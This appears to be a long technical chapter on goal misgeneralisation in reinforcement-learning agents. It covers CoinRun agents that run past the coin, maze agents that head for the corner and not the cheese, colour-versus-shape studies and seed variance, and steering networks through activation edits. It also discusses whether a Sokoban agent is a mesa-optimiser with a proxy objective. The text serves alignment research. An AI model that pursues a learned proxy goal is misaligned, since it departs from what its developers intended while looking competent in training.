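A map of success by cheese position doesn't show where the mouse went when it failed. Watching episodes helps, but one early mistake can spoil the rest of an episode. *AMaze* (2024), which introduces a maze generator for testing agents, calls this problem cumulative failure. An agent that picks the right exit at 90% of junctions gets through ten in a row only 35% of the time (0.9^10). The paper therefore also scores individual decisions in four types of situation: an empty corridor, a corridor with a lure, an intersection with a clue, and an intersection with a trap.

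An arrow map applies the same idea to every open square of a maze. Langosco and colleagues' maze network has no memory, so its next move depends only on the current picture. An experimenter can put the mouse on each square, run the network once, and read off the probability of each move. The arrow's horizontal part is P(right) − P(left), and its vertical part is P(up) − P(down). If the probabilities are 0.6 for right, 0.1 for left, 0.2 for up and 0.1 for down, the arrow points 0.5 right and 0.1 up.

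Following the arrows from any square shows where the mouse tends to end up. If they lead to the corner from all over the maze, the mouse is navigating competently to the wrong place. Two neighbouring arrows that point at each other mark a spot where it will probably get stuck. A very short arrow is ambiguous because opposite moves cancel out, so the mouse may be about equally likely to go left or right, or it may be likely to stay put. The map can also include squares that the mouse would never reach on its own, where its behaviour matters less.

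The most informative arrow is at the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. A maze with only one route between any two squares has at most one decision square for a given starting point, and none if the cheese lies on the way to the corner. In mazes with loops, the experimenter can look for squares where no single move brings the mouse closer to both targets.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right 5 × 5 squares. They used about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top right corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. An agent seeking only the corner would have reached the cheese only by straying from its route, so this result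 is much stronger evidence of goal-seeking than the 59% in CoinRun, where the rate of reaching the coin by accident was over half.

This mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and went to the corner, depending on the maze, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category. Mini and colleagues predicted whether it would get the cheese with 82.4% accuracy using only three distances between the cheese, the corner and the decision square, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they accounted for the number of steps. An experimenter could therefore raise or lower the percentage of mazes in which it gets the cheese by changing how far away the cheese tends to be.

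In some mazes the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner, so missing the cheese does not by itself show that a mouse is pursuing the corner, even when it navigates well.

Mini and colleagues also mapped how readily the mouse goes straight to each square. They scored each square by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the route, which for n moves is the nth root of their product. The product itself would be lower for distant squares simply because they take more moves to reach. Ten moves with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35 but a geometric mean of 0.9, the same as for a single move. On the resulting map, values were higher near the path from the bottom left corner, where the mouse starts, to the top right.

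### Classifying one trained agent

An experimenter who has trained an agent and named a proxy can combine these measurements as follows.

1. Generate a set of non-distinguishing levels and a set of distinguishing levels that require the same skills. Remove the unsolvable ones, and choose a time limit that lets a competent agent visit both targets. Decide now what will count as a high or low score.
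2. Run the trained agent and a random agent on the non-distinguishing levels. If the trained agent falls well short of the best possible return, it hasn't learned the game, and the test of its goal should wait.
3. Run the trained agent on the distinguishing levels. For each episode, record which target it reached first, how many steps it took, and whether and where it died or got stuck.
4. Repeat step 3 with the intended target invisible to the agent, and use the result as B to calculate F.
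5. If F is near 1, the agent is pursuing the intended goal in these levels. If F is near 0 and the agent reaches the proxy target about as often as the levels allow, classify it as goal misgeneralisation. If it reaches neither target and mostly dies, gets stuck or wanders, classify it as a capability failure.
6. If F is in between, or the agent navigates well to some third place, draw arrow maps for a few levels and check whether its choice depends on distance or layout. Report the shares of each outcome instead of forcing a single label.

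## Ruling out rival proxies, image artefacts and random seeds

A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin to the end of the level has misgeneralised, but we can't tell from this which proxy it learned. It may have learned to move right, or to go to the tall wall that closes every level. Both proxies lead to the same behaviour in training, and they still do in the test, because the experimenters moved the coin but not the wall. Anyone who wants to fix the agent with new training levels needs to know which proxy it learned, since those levels have to break the link between that proxy and the coin.

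### The wall or the direction?

Langosco and colleagues first examined the critic, the part of a PPO agent that predicts the agent's return. They gave it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its average estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin's presence made no significant difference to the estimate at any stage.

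The researchers also computed attribution maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences the critic's estimate. The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. But the maps were hard to read, and sometimes buzzsaws, which kill the agent, appeared to raise the estimate. They could not rule out from the maps alone that the coin had some influence.

All this suggests that the agent seeks the wall, so the researchers tested this by making the end wall permeable. An agent seeking the wall should stop there or come back after overshooting. The trained agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent moved on past that point.

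This agent never stayed at the wall in 114 encounters, so we can be 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than about 2.6% of such encounters (3/114). "Move right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

In training, touching the coin ended the episode, so the agent had never been beyond the end wall and had no practice in returning to it. Even an agent that had learned to seek walls might therefore pass through a permeable one, if it had learned to reach them by pressing right. A level with a tall wall to the left of the starting point would be another test for wall-seeking, because a wall-seeking agent would have a reason to go left.

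### Why the actor and the critic can disagree

The critic influences the actor, which chooses moves, only during training, when PPO compares results with the critic's predictions. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) point out that the agent never directly uses these predictions to pick a move, so the actor can choose moves that the critic rates as poor.

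In training, a high value estimate near the wall was also correct, because the coin was always there and the agent had already survived most of the dangers. Discounting has little effect over such distances, so the critic's estimates were probably high near the end mainly because few obstacles remained. To predict returns well in these levels, the critic needs some sign of how near the end is, and the wall is an excellent one. The actor doesn't need this information, because moving right is nearly always correct at any distance from the end.

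Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this difference with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The actor only has to detect whether the part in front of it is defective, while the critic has to predict the reward from all the parts still to come. When they trained PPO agents on Procgen with separate actor and critic networks, the actor's network held 20% less information than a shared network about which training level the agent was in, and 23% more about which action had led from one observation to the next. The critic's network held 35% more information than a shared network about the level and 48% less about the action.

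The CoinRun agent had a shared convolutional network with separate actor and critic networks on top, so these percentages don't apply to it directly. But the actor and critic still served different functions, which may be why they learned different proxies.

An experimenter who looked only at the critic would have named the wrong proxy for the agent's behaviour. In a 2021 post, jbkjr and Langosco concluded that the actor and critic both favoured the end of the level over the coin. Jacob Hilton, who had done interpretability research on CoinRun agents, commented that there was "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end. That description correctly rules out the coin, but "the end of the level" could mean either the wall or the direction, and only the test with the permeable wall distinguished the two.

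Because the actor and critic can disagree, Langosco and colleagues note that an agent could misgeneralise even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation. In their agent, neither the actor nor the critic had learned to value the coin. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found signs that the internal state of their CoinRun agents did not represent the coin at all.

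### A line that the agent often could not see

Hilton's comment also pointed out a mismatch between the training and test images. jbkjr and Langosco had taken an agent from an earlier study and found that the coin generally stopped adding to the critic's estimate once it appeared in random places. But the agent had trained on the original CoinRun, which shows grey squares in the top left of the screen, and they tested it on the Procgen version, which doesn't. The test therefore changed both the coin's position and the look of the game. They found that the agent still ran to the end of the level, so the main result held, but the missing squares could have affected their analysis of the critic.

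Image artefacts had a larger effect in the maze where Langosco and colleagues tested colour against shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 episodes, a count that excludes those where it had to cross the red line on the way. The 2021 post had similarly reported that an agent trained on a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. Both results seemed to show that these agents generalise by colour.

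Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek examined that conclusion in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They ran the original code with several random seeds and found the same preference for the gem. They then looked at the images the network receives, which the game draws at 512 × 512 pixels and shrinks to 64 × 64. At that size, each square of a 25 × 25 maze is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished completely about half the time, while the gem vanished about 20% of the time.

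How much of the 89% could this explain? Suppose an agent has no preference for either object. It goes to whichever one it can see, and chooses evenly if it sees both or neither. The gem is visible in 80% of levels and the line in 50%, so the agent would choose the gem in

0.5 + (0.8 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.65

or 65% of levels. (This holds however often the two objects vanish together.) A score of 65% would therefore be no evidence of a colour preference. The actual score was well above that, so invisibility probably exaggerated the preference without creating it. This assumes that the agent behaves sensibly when it sees no goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may instead have learned a search routine, such as following the left-hand wall, for levels where the line had vanished.

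The yellow line and the yellow gem were also slightly different shades, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it, which would, if anything, have drawn a colour-seeking agent towards the red line.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version to remove these differences. They redrew both objects in pure colours and fixed the maze at 5 × 5, which kept the shapes visible. They also removed dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. A training run took about 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000 agents.

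The researchers still had to allow for agents reaching an object by accident. When they made one object invisible, an agent heading for the other stepped on the invisible one about 20% of the time. An agent that pursues only the gem would therefore reach it first in about 80% of episodes in this maze. The original 89% is not comparable with that figure, because the original mazes had only one route between any two squares. An agent taking the direct route to the gem would cross the line there only when it had to, and those episodes had been excluded.

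### Colour, shape or a single colour channel

The first agent trained in the simpler maze also preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the preference did not depend on the faulty pictures. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the training levels, and tested them all on the same 1,000 new levels. Most agents strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference and still navigated well. When they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, as if they were generalising by shape.

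A computer stores the colour of each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, and the network receives these as three separate pictures, or channels. Pure yellow is 255 in red, 255 in green and 0 in blue. A network trained to find a yellow line can therefore use the red channel, the green channel or both, and the training reward doesn't favour any of these. On a black background, networks that relied on different channels would later show different preferences.

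| Objects in the test | Agent that finds the line through red | Agent that finds the line through green |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | Red line, which looks just like the training line | Yellow gem, because the red line is invisible |
| Green line and yellow gem | Yellow gem, because the green line is invisible | Green line, which looks just like the training line |
| Red line and green line | Red line | Green line |

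An agent that uses the green channel appears to generalise by colour in the top row and by shape in the middle row, so an experimenter who ran only one of these tests would draw the wrong conclusion.

The first 100 agents had trained on textured backgrounds, and their choices fit the table if most used the green channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the textures, whose colours are unevenly spread across the three channels, had made green easier to use. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. The results for the red and green lines were much more alike, and the agents split roughly evenly when they had to choose between the two. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels.

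If the channel explains the preference for the gem, agents that choose the green line over the red line should also choose the yellow gem over the red line. A linear fit across the 100 agents gave an R² of 0.56, meaning that their preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variance in their preference for the gem. Since the agents differed only in their seeds, much of the apparent choice between colour and shape was due to chance.

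The channel does not explain the remaining 44%. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as colour. Another result contradicts the channel explanation more directly. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a red line against black, where only the red channel carries information about the line. A yellow line looks identical in that channel, so these agents should have preferred a yellow line to a red gem. Instead, about half pursued the gem, which the researchers could not explain.

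The preference also depends on more than the general type of network. Brown and Young trained convolutional networks in their own mazes and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. To save computation, they left blue goals out of the second stage of training because they expected blue and red, which each occupy one channel, to behave alike. But in the 5 × 5 maze, agents that preferred the red line lost some competence when choosing between red and green lines, while agents that preferred the green line did not. The colours of the walls or the mouse may have caused this difference, so colours that each occupy one channel may still behave differently in a particular game.

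### What 102 episodes can and cannot show

The original 89% came with a sample size, n = 102, from which we can calculate a standard error:

√(0.89 × 0.11 / 102) ≈ 0.031

The standard error is about 3 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 83% to 95%. This range is an estimate of how often the same trained agent would choose the gem in further episodes of the same kind. It doesn't cover what would happen if someone trained the agent again with a new seed, because all 102 episodes come from one network, which may have settled on its solution by chance.

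To cover retraining, we need to include the variation between agents. If K agents each play n episodes, and their true preferences have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the average is

√(s² / K + p(1 − p) / (K × n))

where p is the average preference. Suppose s is 20 percentage points. One agent with 102 episodes gives a standard error of about 20 points. Testing that agent on 10,000 episodes barely changes this, but ten agents with 102 episodes each bring it down to about 6. With a single agent, the experimenter can't even estimate s.

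Langosco and colleagues report that behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several seeds, and the reanalysis confirmed this for the gem and the red line. But the pair they had not tested, which included the green line, showed how much the agents differed.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training method underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on data like the training data. They distinguish this from a structural failure, where the training data favours the wrong solution. Models whose training differs only in the random seed should share the same defect if the failure is structural, but behave differently if the cause is underspecification. Retraining with new seeds can therefore help show why agents follow a proxy, as well as how often they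 do. However, a strong inductive bias could also lead every agent to the same solution, even when the data allows others.

Results can differ greatly between seeds. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy varied only from 83.6% to 84.8% on ordinary test sentences, but from 0% to 66.2% on sentences that swapped subject and object.

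Seeds affect competence too. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) lists agents whose training on an 8 × 8 grid differed only in the seed. Two of them had nearly equal training scores, 0.39 and 0.40, but succeeded in 67% and 43% of evaluations respectively. An experimenter should therefore plot each agent's preference against its competence, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek do.

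With only a handful of seeds, two training methods can also appear to differ when they do not. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran the same algorithm ten times with the same settings, split the runs into two groups of five, and found a statistically significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016). *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of seeds when comparing methods. According to *Position* (2024), ranking algorithms reliably requires hundreds to thousands of seeds for each algorithm and game.

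Averaging over seeds can also hide differences between agents. Abdel Sadek and colleagues plot the mean return over several seeds with a band of one standard error. A mean halfway between success and failure could come from eight agents that each find the cheese half the time, or from four that always find it and four that always go to the corner. These cases need different explanations, and distinguishing them requires the results for individual agents.

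### Rare outliers

In their largest experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three colour channels, so an agent can detect the line in more ways. They tested every agent on 1,000 levels for each of 11 pairs of objects and searched the results for unusual behaviour.

Agent 439 was the only one of the 512 that both navigated very well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Agent 2875 did worse than random moves when both lines had a single-channel colour. Agent 6406 seemed to have circular preferences, slightly favouring cyan over yellow, yellow over purple, and purple over cyan, but its preferences were all between 45% and 50%, and the researchers put the pattern down to chance. The standard error with 1,000 levels is about 1.6 percentage points, so among 512 agents and 11 pairs a few results will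 be off by 5 points by chance. A strong preference like Agent 439's is far too large to explain this way. Retesting an outlier on new levels takes little extra work and can help distinguish a real preference from chance.

How many agents must an experimenter train to find such an outlier? If one training run in 500 produces it, the probability of seeing none in N runs is (1 − 1/500)^N. This falls to 5% at

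N = ln(0.05) / ln(0.998) ≈ 1,496

so it takes about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The table gives the chance for smaller experiments and for less rare behaviour.

| Training runs | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 57% | 8% | 2% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 63% | 18% |
| 512 | Over 99% | 99% | 64% |
| 1,500 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 95% |

A set of 1,500 runs would take about 1,000 GPU hours in the 5 × 5 maze and 60,000 GPU hours in the original maze. Eight runs that all end the same way don't show that exceptions are rare, since behaviour that occurs in up to 31% of runs would have at least a 5% chance of not appearing in any of the eight.

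The 1 in 500 figure is uncertain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

Some outliers can be spotted during training. *PolyPythias* (2025) compares 50 training runs of small language models, most of which developed in very similar ways, and identifies a few outliers. Two of these had sudden spikes in their training error, according to *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025). Agent 439 was harder to spot because it navigated very well and stood out only when the researchers offered it a particular pair of objects.

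### Controls to run before naming a proxy

Most of the controls below involve changing one feature of an input, keeping everything else fixed, and seeing whether the output changes. D'Amour and colleagues call this contrastive evaluation.

| Rival explanation | Control | Result that counts against the proposed proxy |
|---|---|---|
| A different proxy leads to the same place | Build a level where the two proxies lead to different places, as the permeable wall does | The agent follows the rival proxy |
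| The agent can't see one of the objects | View the pictures at the size the network receives, and count how often each object vanishes | The preference disappears in levels where both objects are visible |
| The agent uses one colour channel | Test several colours with each shape, on plain and textured backgrounds | The agent seems to follow colour in one pair and shape in another |
| The agent reaches the object by accident | Make that object invisible | The agent reaches it just as often |
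| The test changed something else in the picture | Restore the other features, such as the grey squares in CoinRun | The behaviour changes although the object hasn't moved |
| The training run was unusual | Retrain with new seeds and plot every agent separately | Other competent agents choose differently |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues replace pictures with grids of zeros and ones, which removes shades, textures and shrinking. How the experimenter encodes the objects still has an effect, as the six grids for the dish showed.

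The controls other than retraining should come first because they are quick and need only one trained agent. If retraining agents on the original game takes too much compute, the experimenter can build a smaller version, but should first check that it reproduces the original behaviour. Even then, a smaller game may lead to different solutions. Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their 5 × 5 maze may have been too uniform for agents to learn a meaningful notion of shape, and they expect agents trained on more complex images to show real preferences between colour and shape.

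## Looking for the goal inside the network

The permeable wall in CoinRun worked because it made the rival proxies lead to different behaviour. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every level an experimenter can think of, watching the agent for longer won't help, but the experimenter can still look inside the network. Researchers can read every activation (each number the network computes between receiving a picture and choosing a move), and they can overwrite activations to see what the agent does. For example, a mouse needs the cheese's exact position to seek the cheese but not to seek the corner, so overwriting the network's record of that position should change the mouse's moves only if it is seeking the cheese.

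Studies of this kind make claims of different strengths, which are easy to confuse. Information is decodable if a separate program can read it off the activations. It affects action if changing it changes what the agent does. It functions as a goal only if the agent uses its skills to bring something about in varied circumstances. The positions of walls could be decodable and affect action, because a mouse has to steer round walls, but this wouldn't show that walls are the mouse's goal. A failure to decode can also be informative, because a network that contains no information about the coin, as seems to be true of some CoinRun agents, can't be pursuing it.

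### When the maze network goes for the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 maze agents, each with the cheese in a top right region of a different size, from 1 × 1 to 15 × 15 squares. The agent whose choices Mini and colleagues predicted from three distances had trained with the 5 × 5 region. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. All 15 agents went through the same PPO training, with a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese.

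The researchers chose the three distances from 11 candidate features. Six of the 11 predicted the outcome better than always guessing "cheese", and three of those kept the same sign in all 2,000 random splits of the data. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese if

- the cheese was far from the top right square in a straight line,
- it was many steps from the decision square, where the routes to cheese and corner split, or
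- it was far from the decision square in a straight line.

The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered most. Removing it lowered accuracy from 82.4% to 75.9%, while removing either of the other two variables lowered it by less than one percentage point. The mouse was therefore most likely to pursue cheese that was close to where cheese had been in training.

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues. They also infer that seeing cheese nearby triggers cheese-seeking, because straight-line distance would not affect an agent that only maximised discounted reward. Only the number of steps to the cheese would matter. The inference is weaker for the other agents. Among 13 agents with training regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese had no effect in three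 and a slight effect in the opposite direction in a fourth. Each check used only about 550 mazes.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid that roughly maps the picture, so there are 32,768 activations in all. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels while moving the cheese and found 11 in which the positive activations moved with it.

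To test whether these channels affect the mouse's moves, the researchers replaced the activations in all 11 with activations from a different maze. If the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. If the cheese was in the same place, it changed in only 11%. The channels therefore affect the mouse's moves mainly by carrying information about where the cheese is, though the 11% suggests that they also carry something else.

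The contrast is weaker when averaged over every square of a maze. Replacing the channels changed the move probabilities by 1.26% on average with cheese at random positions and 0.88% with cheese in the same place. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Large changes at a few important squares can have little effect on an average like this.

The researchers then tried to steer the mouse by setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position corresponding to a square they chose. The mouse often went towards that square instead of the real cheese, but the edit sometimes failed to redirect it. Steering was harder when the chosen square was far from the route to the top right corner.

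They measured this by removing the cheese and taking the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct route to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. A mouse that makes each correct move with probability 0.695 has only a 2.6% chance of walking ten squares without a wrong or wasted move (0.695^10), though it can still arrive after correcting its mistakes. Putting real cheese on the square attracted the mouse more strongly than either edit, so the network must also use information about the cheese that these channels don't carry.

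### Computing and subtracting a cheese vector

Mini and colleagues' other method compares the network's activations on two nearly identical pictures.

1. Put the mouse at its starting square in the bottom left, with the cheese in place. Run the network once and record the 32,768 activations.
2. Delete the cheese from the picture and record the activations again.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. The result is the cheese vector, v, for that maze.
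4. Put the cheese back and let the mouse walk. At every step, subtract v from the activations in that layer and let the rest of the network compute the move as usual.

If A stands for the activations, the calculation is

v = A(cheese, start) − A(no cheese, start)

A′ = A(cheese, current square) − v

Suppose one activation at the start is 0.6 with cheese and −0.2 without, so its entry in v is 0.8. At the starting square, the subtraction gives −0.2, and the mouse must behave as if there were no cheese. Once the mouse has moved, the activation might be 0.7. The subtraction then gives −0.1, which may not match what the network would compute in a maze without cheese, and the network was not trained to handle such values.

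Subtracting the vector cut the median probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes. Adding it had almost no effect.

Adding the vector had little effect, although it should have made the mouse keener if the vector represented how strongly the mouse is drawn to cheese. Mini and colleagues suggest that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location from the network. This would explain why adding it does little, since the network can already detect the cheese. In several mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse behave just as it did when there was no cheese, but in at least one maze it did not, so this explanation is incomplete.

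The vector's limited transfer also fits this explanation. A cheese vector from one maze works in another with different walls, but only if the cheese is within about two squares of its position in the first maze. The researchers judged this from examples and did not measure it systematically. Stopping the mouse from seeking cheese wherever the cheese is placed would require a separate vector for each part of the maze.

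### The top-right vector

To strengthen the pull of the corner, the researchers edited a maze so that an open path led to its extreme top right square. They ran the network on the edited maze and on the original, with the mouse at the start both times, and subtracted the original's activations from the edited maze's. (The formula in the main text of their paper has the opposite order, but the appendix gives this one.)

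Adding the top-right vector made the mouse more likely to head for the corner from the decision square. In one maze where the mouse had settled well short of the corner, it now went all the way. The vector often worked in other mazes too. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects at once, although the researchers had expected the two to interfere. But subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner.

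Mini and colleagues hypothesise that the network tracks a priority for reaching the corner and that the vector raises it. A simpler possibility is that the vector only carries the information that a path leads to the top right, since the two mazes differ in whether it is open. A mouse already inclined to go there would then go further. If the vector controlled a priority that could go up or down, subtracting it would probably have an effect, but it does nothing.

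### Maps inside maze-solving transformers

None of these experiments shows whether the mouse's network compares possible routes before it moves. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* proposed studying internal search in small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, trained to find the shortest paths through mazes. Mazes and their solutions have a well-understood structure, which should make search easier to recognise.

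The first results concerned how the network represents the maze's layout. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) studied a transformer that reads a text description of a maze and then writes out a path. The paper used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a weighted sum of activations. The probes could reconstruct the maze's walls from the activations at a single point in the text, the marker that opens the path.

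Researchers tried to change a transformer's path by editing what such probes had found, but failed. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, had more success with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few active features drawn from a large set. The team applied the method to two transformers that solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes, and found features for individual connections between neighbouring squares. Switching a feature on or off could make the transformer write a path for a maze with that connection added or removed, though switching features on worked better than switching them off.

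One of the two transformers used two features for each connection, one specific to that connection and one nearly the same for all of them. Spies and colleagues think this explains the earlier failures, because pushing activations along a single probe's direction would disturb both features. The transformer was using the information, but the probe had not isolated it well enough to edit.

These features represent the maze's layout, but they don't show how the transformer finds a path through it. The transformer also has little opportunity to learn a wrong goal in this experiment, because the text names the target square and every training path ends there.

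### Plans inside Sokoban agents

The evidence of search is better in Sokoban agents. Each level has an 8 × 8 playing area with four boxes and four targets. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The network in these studies has a memory and runs its three layers three times before each move.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* defines planning as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting them influence behaviour. The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever would. Each probe received only the 32 activations at that square in one layer. These probes did far better than probes given the same square of the raw level, which suggests that the network had already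 computed the answer and the probes were only reading it. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the plans they decoded became more accurate predictions of its later actions.

The researchers then tried to make the agent follow worse plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations to mark the squares on the short route as never used and the start of the long route as the way to go. With edits to the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of the levels that tested its own path, and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6% of those that tested the box's path. Random edits of similar size achieved this in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs, so they were less varied than 200 separate designs would be.

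*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on difficult standard levels. The table compares how well the probes decoded information with how often editing that information changed the agent's action as intended. The F1 score measures accuracy and penalises both false alarms and misses. The best-case column counts an edit as successful if any of several alternatives worked.

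| What the probe predicts | F1 score for decoding | Average effect on action | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

A probe decoded information about the next box fairly well, but editing that information changed the agent's action only about one time in 18.

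The plans also explained why the agent sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level, even though each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Circling gave it more time to plan. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and making it wait six steps at the start removed about three-quarters of the early circles. An experimenter who only watched the agent might have attributed the circles to incompetence.

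Later work on the same network showed that a low score for an edit doesn't prove that the network ignores the information. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the network's channels directly instead of using probes, and found that 59 of the 96 channels hold the plan. For example, a high activation at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement changed its action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% at best using the probe. The probe had also given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. When the researchers erased what the 59 channels carried over from one computation to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

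The researchers could also trace in the network's weights how it builds a plan. The plan grows one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If it runs into a wall, a negative activation spreads back along the path and erases the last part, so another route can grow. Where two routes compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. In one level, the researchers made the negative activations at a wall positive, and the plan went through it.

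### Is the Sokoban agent a mesa-optimiser?

A mesa-optimiser searches for options that score well on an objective it represents internally. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that their network did not search in this sense. They found no representation of how good each plan was, and the levels that needed more thinking time were not the ones where A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine more positions.

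A year later, Taufeeque and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, took the opposite view. They argue that the plan channels also work as a measure of value, because targets raise the activations along a route, obstacles lower them, and the network keeps the route with the higher activations. They present the agent as proof that mesa-optimisers exist.

The reward favours short routes because each step incurs a penalty, but the plan channels do not record a route's length. In one experiment, the researchers set the network's memory to begin with two unfinished routes for a box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each needing two more squares. The network chose the 13-square route, whose activations were stronger when both were complete. When the long route needed three more squares and the short one needed two, the network chose the short one.

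The network seems to favour whichever route connects first. Plans normally grow from nothing at a steady rate, so the first route to connect is usually the shortest. Connecting first is therefore a proxy for being short. The proxy does little harm in this game, and it would be very hard to distinguish from a preference for short routes by watching the agent play.

Whether the agent is a mesa-optimiser depends on how strictly one reads "represents". The network builds candidate routes, discards some and keeps others, which can reasonably be called search. But its preference for short routes comes from the speed at which plans grow, not from a stored score, so someone who requires an explicit objective could say that the agent has a search procedure but no separate objective. Taufeeque and colleagues also can't yet explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes, or why tiny, apparently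 irrelevant changes to a level sometimes change its plan. They found the same main structures in four more training runs, but every run used the same network design, which repeats its computation before every move and may make this kind of planning easier to learn.

### What would count as finding a goal

A plan can affect an agent's actions without being its goal. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped imposing a bad plan on the Sokoban agent, it usually formed a better one and followed it. Overwriting the plan had not changed whatever made the agent push boxes to targets.

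It is unclear whether editing the maze network's cheese channels changed the mouse's goal or only the network's record of where the cheese is. Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations, and after the edits the mouse did use its navigation skills to reach the places they chose. But telling a hungry person that dinner is in a different room also changes where they go, without changing what they want. The channels supply the cheese's location, but the experiments do not show where in the network the tendency to approach cheese resides, or how the network weighs it against the tendency to go to the corner.

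A stronger test would look for an edit that changes what the agent pursues wherever the objects are. For the mouse, a single vector, computed once, would have to work in any maze, weakening cheese-seeking when subtracted and strengthening it when added. The cheese vector meets neither requirement. The top-right vector comes closer because it often works in other mazes, but it works in only one direction. Mini and colleagues also knew beforehand how the mouse behaved when the cheese moved. A harder test of inspection would be to examine an agent using only its training mazes, predict which way it will go when the cheese moves, and then check the prediction by moving the cheese.

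## Predicting the learned goal from the training history

An experimenter can try to predict an agent's goal from a record of its training, without examining its network. Brown and Young tried this with their 298 maze agents. They trained many of the agents on one object and then on another, and measured what the agents pursued afterwards. They also built a small mathematical model that uses only the training history to predict which of two objects an agent will choose.

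### Training on one goal, then another

Every square of the 8 × 8 mazes has a 20% chance of being a wall. In the simplest version, a maze contains one goal object, such as a red cross. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and each earlier step gives a reward of −0.1. The goals come in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring), which makes 12 objects.

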